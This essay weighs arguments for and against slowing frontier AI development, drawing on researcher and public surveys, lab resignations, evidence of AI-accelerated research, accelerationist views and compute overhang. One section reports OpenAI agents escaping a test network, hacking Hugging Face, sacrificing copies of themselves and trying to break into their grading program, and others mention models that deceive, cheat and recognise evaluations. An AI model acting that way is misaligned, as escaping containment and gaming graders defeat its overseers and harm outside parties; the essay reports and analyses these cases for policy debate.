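In 2023 slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower, but with 675 answers the difference could easily be due to chance. Four out of five chose the current speed or one step either side of it, so most did not want a drastic change. A year later, 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower. The share who wanted slower progress had hardly changed, though more of them chose "much slower".

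Neither survey specified how much slower progress would be. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" might be happy with a two-week wait like the one Anthropic has adopted, or might want a year between frontier models. The question also did not mention laws or pauses, so a researcher could prefer slower progress and still oppose every proposal for bringing it about. Respondents had to assume that everyone would slow down equally, so they could ignore the risk of a rival getting ahead, and fewer might want their own country to slow down alone.

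Researchers agree much more about safety research than about speed. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more of it, over twice the share who wanted slower progress. The median respondent also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Many researchers also expect great benefits, which may help explain why most do not want to slow down despite this risk. In 2023, 68% thought that AI able to outdo people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, and anyone who expects it to cure diseases has a reason to want it soon.

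Many researchers also worry most about things that slower development would not fix. In 2024, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher could name a different main concern and still think the risk of extinction was 10%, so the two results don't contradict each other.

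The people who answered the surveys may differ from those who didn't. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the 2023 invitation. If so, the surveys overestimate the share of researchers who want slower progress.

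Grace and colleagues point out that response rates near 10% are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the comparison only works for traits that can be looked up for people who never replied, so it can't show whether researchers who worry about AI were more or less likely to respond.

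Frontier lab staff are probably under-represented too, because their companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. The age of the data may matter even more, since respondents answered before GPT-5's release and about 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In a much newer but small survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 at random, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower, so the result doesn't prove that opinion has shifted since 2024. The questions also differ. A university researcher who works on small models might want frontier development to slow down and the rest of AI to speed up.

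In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a higher figure, with more than half of researchers in a new survey favouring slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the Cybernews survey with the people who wanted to stop included. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who might accept a short delay with people who want no more frontier models.

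About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

The results of such surveys depend heavily on which researchers take part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged more than 3. A survey that recruited mostly through safety organisations could therefore report that "AI experts" are deeply alarmed, while one that recruited engineers could report the opposite. The AI Impacts surveys avoid much of this problem by inviting people based on where they publish.

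### The American public

Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but she names no poll. The figure is plausible, since earlier polls on related questions found similar majorities. However, people who think AI is moving too fast may not want anyone to stop it, and the wording of a poll affects its results.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60% of respondents in polls about the 2023 pause letter supported a six-month pause. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording in April 2023 and estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but a 51% majority is much easier to lose than a 60% one once opponents start to campaign.

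*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites another Rethink Priorities poll, in which 59% of 2,407 Americans backed the "Pause letters". The paper uses that name for both the letter calling for a pause and the later one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not call for one. The 59% figure is therefore poor evidence of support for a pause.

Gallup found much stronger support in 2025 when it set speed against safety. Of 3,128 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. This is strong evidence that Americans value such rules, but weaker evidence that they want AI to slow down, because the question presented slower development only as a consequence of something popular. Support for slowing would probably be lower if respondents were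 told that China was close behind or that AI would bring cures for cancer, and higher if they were told about job losses, but none of these polls measured how large those effects are.

The public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. In a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Despite this difference, majorities of both groups (58% of the public and 56% of the experts) worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

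SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. People can find today's chatbots helpful and still fear a future superintelligence, but it is hard to believe that more than half the country reached this conclusion after careful thought. Their answers may express general unease more than a considered estimate.

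The public also seems to expect slower progress than experts do. In a long-running panel that collects forecasts from both, the public predicted less progress in 71% of cases. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. If the experts are right, people who already think AI is moving too fast will see it move faster than they expect. They might then demand a slowdown more loudly, or get used to the technology and worry less.

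### Dissent inside the labs

Lab staff see models months before the public does, so their objections may rest on information nobody else has, and this advantage could grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

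The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. The lab researchers may know more, or they may have absorbed the assumptions of companies that sell the idea of rapid progress to investors. The interviewees also disagreed about remedies, and some argued that certain measures could be worse than the problem, so even people who share a fear may not agree on slowing down.

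The most prominent act of dissent in 2026 was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build self-improving superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible lab. His criticism of Anthropic's reasoning carried more authority than an outside critic's would have, because he had worked there.

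Coxon's warning is also more credible because it seems to have cost him money. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity, his promised stake in the company, had vested. That suggests he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk, and his expertise was in training models rather than predicting their effects on the world.

*The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel, notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said within days of Coxon's resignation that AI development needed to slow down. Altman had already spoken about slowing down in July, after the Hugging Face attack, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that month. The resignation may therefore not have caused the statements, and may mostly have brought public attention to an argument already under way inside the companies.

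One of his former colleagues, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams, responded but stayed at the company. He said publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. His estimate is much more frightening than the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, which had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. He may think that safety work needs people like him inside the lab, and an outsider who counted only resignations would overlook him.

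Employees also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Many own shares in their employer, and publicly calling for a slowdown may reduce the value of those shares. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon left. But owning shares could also give employees of leading labs a reason to support a rule that slowed every lab equally, since it might protect those labs from new competitors. Most signatories of the July letter probably had sincere motives, but their financial interests make it harder to read the letter as neutral expert opinion.

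Companies have sometimes given staff another reason not to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later described the shrinking of its safety staff, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. For years, outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed quiet because they were content or because they wanted to keep their equity.

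Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain safety staff at the largest developers from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers. The law helps an employee who has found evidence of a specific danger, but it offers much less to a pretraining researcher who thinks every lab, including his own, is going too fast.

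## The arguments for slowing down

The most influential case for slower AI came from a man whose company builds it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, that labs must improve their models more slowly. Within 48 hours Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Its argument runs roughly as follows:

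1. Since about the summer of 2026 AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI now helps to build AI.
2. Badly aligned AI agents have already attacked computers outside a lab, and more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.
3. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to teach researchers how to make later ones safe.
4. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk.
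5. Labs should therefore slow the rate at which they improve their models.

The argument for slowing down depends on researchers learning something in the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only postpone the damage. The acceleration makes delay more urgent, but delay could be useful without it.

Anthropic has since narrowed its call to slow down. Ten days after the September essay, it released a stronger model, Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports Anthropic's explanation that its call rested largely on the expectation that labs will soon be able to train models that fully automate AI research. That explanation is consistent with the release, but readers of the essay could fairly have expected the slowdown to start with the next model.

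### What the time is for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens slowing down to study their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

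Katja Grace had already suggested some uses for the time in "Let's think about slowing down AI", an essay of December 2022. She complained that people who feared an AI catastrophe had hardly considered slowing the technology. Her broad definition of slowing down included persuading researchers, funders and chip makers to hold back, and drawing up precautions for labs to take in well-defined future situations. None of this requires a capable model. If the labs had agreed in 2023 on what to do when agents break out of a test, they would have had a plan ready in July 2026.

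Her answer works better for governance than for technical research, where Amodei has a point but overstates it. The 2017 method of training a model on people's judgments, which later helped make ChatGPT, came from experiments on systems far weaker than those of 2023. Some alignment research can start early, although nobody could have studied how a group of agents conspires before such agents existed.

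### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR plotted the company's benchmark scores over time, including scores for three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae, the scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

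METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, that means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the timing also fits, because the scores began to climb faster around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

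However, AI may not have started the acceleration. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it had interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI's share of the speed-up grew mostly during 2026, and there are only a few months of data on the effect that worries Amodei most.

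Anthropic has changed its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research. Its safety framework sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In May METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for failing to support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and badly framed. In a new report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers and said the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its present pace and what it expects of its next models. It had planned to have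 much stronger security and monitoring in place by then. 80,000 Hours notes that the company has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If he is right, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main part. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

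Ramez Naam's objection about messy work still applies. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known chart uses a 50% success threshold, which tells an employer little about reliability. Both criticisms are stronger against forecasts of superintelligence than against the claim of acceleration, because an unreliable model can still save a researcher a great deal of time if the researcher can quickly discard its failures.

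The staff's impressions are much less useful. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats this as very weak evidence, and its own experiments found far smaller effects. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with newer tools, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be larger, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that AI may have helped most.

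Even if the staff were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish the whole job only about twice as fast, since the other 45% would take as long as before. For a lab, the slow part might be waiting for a large experiment to run. This is the usual reason to expect diminishing returns from automation, although the slow part shrinks if AI learns to do that too.

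Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on the definition. Few people dispute that AI now helps to build better AI. Full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because Anthropic's researchers still run the process and use Claude mainly as an assistant. The main dispute is whether each better model will speed up progress again. 80,000 Hours imagines two years' worth of progress happening in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, and then in three months and six weeks. If the halving never stopped, unlimited progress would fit into two years, so something would have to stop it, but nobody knows how soon. METR found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and is not confident.

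Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it’s hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public evidence shows little more than this, but that may be enough for Amodei's argument. Even at Ord's lower figure of 1.4, progress that once took three years would take about two years and two months, and safety researchers would lose about ten months unless their own work sped up as much.

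### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the network where they were taking a test. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and hacked Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

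The incident shows that a misaligned AI system can harm people outside a lab before its developer releases it and without a criminal directing it, which was previously hypothetical. It is also evidence against relying on a developer's own test environment to contain a system. Amodei mentions similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own, which makes it harder to blame the incident on one careless team.

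The agents' attempt to get into the grading program looks like an extreme form of cheating in an exam. The incident does not show that they had any lasting aim of gaining power. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he offers no calculation for this. His scenario depends on capability rising while alignment stays about as bad, and on defenders not using the same models to fix the flaws first. More capable agents might also hide their actions better, so the next incident could last much longer before anyone noticed.

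The remedy for such hacks depends greatly on whether they reflect an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers the distinction irrelevant, and he may be right as far as the existence of danger is concerned. If the cause was careless isolation of a test network, a lab could fix that without slowing its research. But if training for high scores tends to produce agents that treat safeguards as obstacles, better isolation would only contain the problem until agents found the next hole. Haste makes both problems worse, and the incident could easily have involved both.

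### One or two years, or many

Amodei would use his "extra year or two" for better operational discipline, alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He does not derive the figure from a model of how long alignment takes. A company could probably close many of its security gaps in a year, but nobody has a comparable schedule for interpretability.

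The AI Futures Project thinks Dario Amodei has badly underestimated how much AI development needs to slow down. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. America's lead over China is much shorter than the delay he wants, so he thinks the delay probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one.

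Amodei and Mowshowitz differ mainly over whether the methods that keep today's models safe will work on much more capable ones. Amodei believes that careful training, safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution would be enough for a superintelligence. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also weakens his own case, because if the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about today's, the same may be true of today's models and a superintelligence.

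He reasonably replies that present models already deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of failure. Pacing would also keep giving them slightly stronger models to study, which a long pause would not. But learning this way is safe only if the first dangerous model is not much more capable than the last safe one, and faster research makes large jumps in capability more likely.

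The measures Anthropic has proposed so far fall well short of even Amodei's own figure. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wants in law would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. In the group's model, the postponed pretraining run adds a delay of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

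The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85, whereas he wants to stop the car. The analogy is a good argument against a token slowdown, but it assumes that there is a cliff nearby and that the driver can learn nothing by moving. Someone who thinks driving slowly gives time to spot the edge would reasonably choose to crawl rather than stop.

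### Time alone is not enough

Delaying a model does not by itself make it safer. If a lab postponed its next model and moved the idle staff to product features, it would face the same danger later, knowing hardly any more about how to handle it. The rest of the world might use the delay to strengthen its defences, but the models would be no better aligned.

The value of a slowdown depends heavily on how much of the labs' resources go to safety. If Anthropic raised safety's share of a fixed amount of research compute from 6% to a third, safety research would get as much compute in one year as it would otherwise get in about five and a half. Two extra years at 6% would add much less than one year at a third. Lifland's many years might also shrink somewhat if labs moved most of their best researchers to alignment.

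Compute can replace time only up to a point. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and a new researcher needs years to become good. Some faults also show up only after months of use. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic admits in its prospectus that models' awareness of being evaluated is a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Nobody knows whether ten times the staff would solve that problem in a tenth of the time. The best case for slowing down therefore combines delay with a transfer of people and compute, and a plan with only one of the two would be much weaker.

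### Consent and public deliberation

Another argument for slowing down would hold even if AI were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Frontier AI will change nearly everyone's life, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them so much. At present a few executives make those decisions faster than legislatures can debate them, so the executives should slow down until public institutions can take part. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, writing that society "must have a say" and that pacing would give it time to deliberate. He had already written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

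Consent is hard to obtain even for a slowdown, because delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to find. Amodei feels this himself, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A democratic vote could settle the disagreement without satisfying everyone, but it would have to offer a real choice, and the public might choose speed.

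Citizens also can't sensibly debate the pace of AI research while the most useful evidence about it is private. Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting METR's report, but the redactions also let the company decide what the public may know. A slowdown would give people more time to debate, but without more disclosure they would still be relying on poor evidence.

The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set the pace. He notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race, and adds in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic's public prospectus supports his suspicion. According to Mowshowitz, the company says that using AI to improve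 AI is the core of its business plan and that it would lose to rivals without it. People with a conflict of interest can still be right about the danger, but the conflict is a strong reason to want someone else to set the pace.

### Present harms and jobs

For the AI ethics community, the most natural argument for slowing down is that institutions have not dealt with the harms of the last generation of models and should not have to face a new generation every few months. Courts are still working out who is liable for those harms, and Europe has postponed its rules on AI in hiring and credit. Every new model adds uses that officials have not yet considered.

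This is a good argument for catching up, but a pause in training would leave existing tools running. A pause would mainly help by giving regulators time to deal with one set of problems before the next arrives. That helps only if they use the time, and governments that would rather not regulate could easily waste a two-year pause.

Speed matters more directly for work, because the same technology can do much more harm to workers when it arrives quickly, even if the final number of jobs is the same. If careers last 40 years and a trade employs equal numbers at every age, about 2.5% of its workers retire each year. Employers can shrink the trade by 2% a year without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. If AI removes 20% of the jobs in a year, most of those who leave will have years of working life left.

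Slowing the development of frontier models does not guarantee slower adoption, because employers could go on replacing staff with models they already have. Even slower adoption still hurts young people who can't get a first job. The jobs argument for slowing down is much stronger if AI that can do nearly all office work would otherwise arrive suddenly, because a delay of a few years would give governments time to change taxes, training and benefits.

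### Would slower progress cost much?

Businesses may lose less from a slowdown than investors fear, because most have barely used the models they already have. The National cites a Stanford report in which 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one business function last year, but the use of AI agents stayed below 10% in almost every function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of American working hours by August 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. Factories also took a long time to benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. On this view, if development of frontier models paused, firms would still have years of profitable work to do in reorganising themselves.

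The adoption figures are sound evidence of unused potential, although more than a year is a long time in AI. They are weaker evidence that better models would add little. If firms hold back because present models make too many mistakes, as Marcus's complaint about reliability suggests, a more reliable model might spread quickly without much reorganisation. The National also cites METR's finding that programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI as a sign of organisational trouble, but that trial tested individuals on code they knew well, so it is weak evidence about how companies are run.

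*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slowing down would make AI progress faster overall, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is true only if hurrying causes accidents and those accidents lose more time than the hurry saves. For example, a lab working at four-fifths of full speed gets ahead of a full-speed rival only if the rival loses more than a fifth of its time to stoppages.

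Nobody has shown that the losses in AI are that large, but a single bad accident could make them so. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators approved no new reactor for more than thirty years. Rising costs had cut orders before the accident, so it was not the only cause. But a technology can be delayed for decades after an accident that kills nobody, so an accelerationist who wants AI's benefits soon has reason to avoid frightening the public to a similar degree.

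## The arguments against slowing down

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) thinks caution did the damage in nuclear power, because it left the United States without the thousand reactors that President Nixon wanted. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, and calls its effect on nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He does not want anyone to repeat it with AI.

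### The accelerationist tradition

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter, where a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained it that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life and intelligence are unusually good at this. They see capitalism as a form of intelligence too, since it moves resources to whoever makes the most use of them. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

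Their case against regulation can be made without the physics. They think society is too complex for any official to model, so people running many competing experiments will find good uses for a technology faster than a central planner would. Rules, they argue, reduce the variety of experiments and so slow everyone's learning.

Followers of e/acc also feel no particular allegiance to biological life, and expect intelligence to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. This explains much of the alarm among safety researchers, who see a future run by machines instead of people as the disaster to avoid. One contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Jezos, who does not expect AI to kill everyone, and says the real disagreement is over whether markets alone make AI safe.

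The argument from physics is the weakest, because something isn't good just because the universe tends towards it. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The argument about markets is much better, but it assumes that the people who take a risk also bear the harm. OpenAI's escaped agents harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer and so couldn't punish OpenAI by shopping elsewhere.

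Andreessen, a venture capitalist, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience, and lists Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". His list of bad ideas includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" alongside "existential risk", so he rejects both communities that work on AI governance. His best economic point comes from William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep about 2% of the value of their inventions. If that held for AI, the public would lose about 49 times as much from a slowdown as the labs would. But the estimate is an average over past inventions, and it can't show whether the next AI model will do more good than harm.

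Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay does great harm. But he doesn't think AI is just another technology, because it could become more capable than people and leave nobody to repair the damage. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

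Buterin's historical examples apply only partly to AI. As he stresses, London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer got better because people acted deliberately, but they had years to notice and fix those problems. In *d/acc* (2025), he addresses the objection he found most compelling. The objection is that if AI as able as people is only three years away, there is no time to build all the defences he proposes, so somebody must also slow the dangerous technology. He would start with liability, making users, deployers and developers pay for harm. He also suggests, more unusually, extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks for an attack, so that they have a reason to secure it.

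If that were not enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Although he is an accelerationist, he wants the means to pause, which puts him fairly close to the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### The victims of delay

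About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean about six million more deaths. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". A delay would also reduce income. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so if AI added one percentage point to annual growth, starting a year late would reduce output by more than $1 trillion in every later year.

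The word is too strong, since it would also apply to spending money on a holiday instead of medical research. But the victims of delay are real people, who are easy to forget because nobody knows their names. Buterin complains that medical ethics treats 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic.

Both calculations depend on guesses about what AI will do, and a delay in training models may not delay cures by the same amount, because drugs also need years of trials. If AI already suggests promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, a better model would mostly add to the backlog. A pause can also exempt medicine. Buterin raises the idea of banning extremely advanced AI research except for biomedical work. Such an exception would help only if specialised tools are good enough for that work, because a general model that is good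 at biology is often good at other things too.

Supporters of pacing also say that critics exaggerate how much delay they want. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a post in which Dean Ball says that he and most of the other July letter signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. That pace would be slow only compared with the explosive growth they fear. A patient might still lose something from the delay, but much less than from a ten-year halt.

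Businesses' slow adoption of AI answers this objection less well than it answers worries about profits. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts a bank that still can't produce a chatbot able to sort out a funds transfer with OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts claiming to answer 377 open questions in mathematics. The bank would lose little from a pause, but scientists might lose a lot because they can use a more capable model as soon as it exists. Comparing the lives lost to delay with those it might save is a task for formal models.

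### Compute overhang

Factories can keep making chips during a pause in training. If that computing power builds up unused, labs could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, a problem known as compute overhang.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and labs stop training for one year but keep installing chips at the old rate. If their last run before the pause used one unit of compute, their first run after it could use five. Without the pause, they might have trained models with two and then three and a half units, and testers could have studied each one. The table shows how the largest possible jump depends on the growth in chips during the pause.

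| Growth in available compute | After a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 5 times | 25 times |
| Twofold a year | 2 times | 4 times |
| None | No jump | No jump |

Even the fivefold jump only takes the labs to where they would have been without a pause, because they can't recover the computing time lost while chips sat idle for a year. The harm comes from skipping the intermediate models, which matters a great deal if people learn about each model's dangers by studying a slightly weaker one. Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If researchers made training three times as efficient during the year, the five-unit run would be equivalent to a 15-unit run using the old methods.

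The obvious reply is that a pause would reduce investment in chips. Companies buy many of them to train better models, so a long ban on training would make a new data centre much harder to justify. A short, unexpected pause would reduce investment less, because suppliers would already have taken orders and companies would still need chips to serve customers. A long pause would reduce it more, but would also give the remaining growth in the number of chips more time to add up.

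An AI Impacts post concluded that other technologies had not shown this kind of overhang. That is only mildly reassuring because, as one reader replied, most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper even during a pause.

Regulators can also avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they let labs increase the largest training run by half at each step, four steps would cover the fivefold gap, with time for testing between them. The same method would also work for pacing development without pausing it. However, unused chips would make cheating more rewarding, because a company that broke the limit could get several steps ahead with chips it already owned. Regulators would have to enforce the limit most strictly when the pressure to lift it was greatest.

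### Whether a pause would help research

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the autumn of 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that a pause would harm the alignment research it was meant to help. Her main reason was that researchers find out whether an alignment method works by trying it on models, and a pause would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker models. She expected the field to enter a "winter", in which plausible but false ideas became accepted because nobody could test them. She also feared that a pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely and drive research underground or to countries with laxer rules.

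Her point about feedback looks right in hindsight. GPT-4 could not have produced anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and that attack taught safety researchers things they could hardly have learned from theory alone. But her argument is weaker against a pause today, because researchers would still have models much more capable than GPT-4 to study, including some that the labs have not released. If they have more evidence than they can analyse, another model may add little for a while.

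Some supporters of a pause presented it as a stopgap until countries could agree on lasting rules. In the discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose asked what would happen if they never agreed. That is a fair question for anyone who proposes a national pause, but it also applies to continuing development, since labs that keep going while they wait for an agreement may reach dangerous models before there is one.

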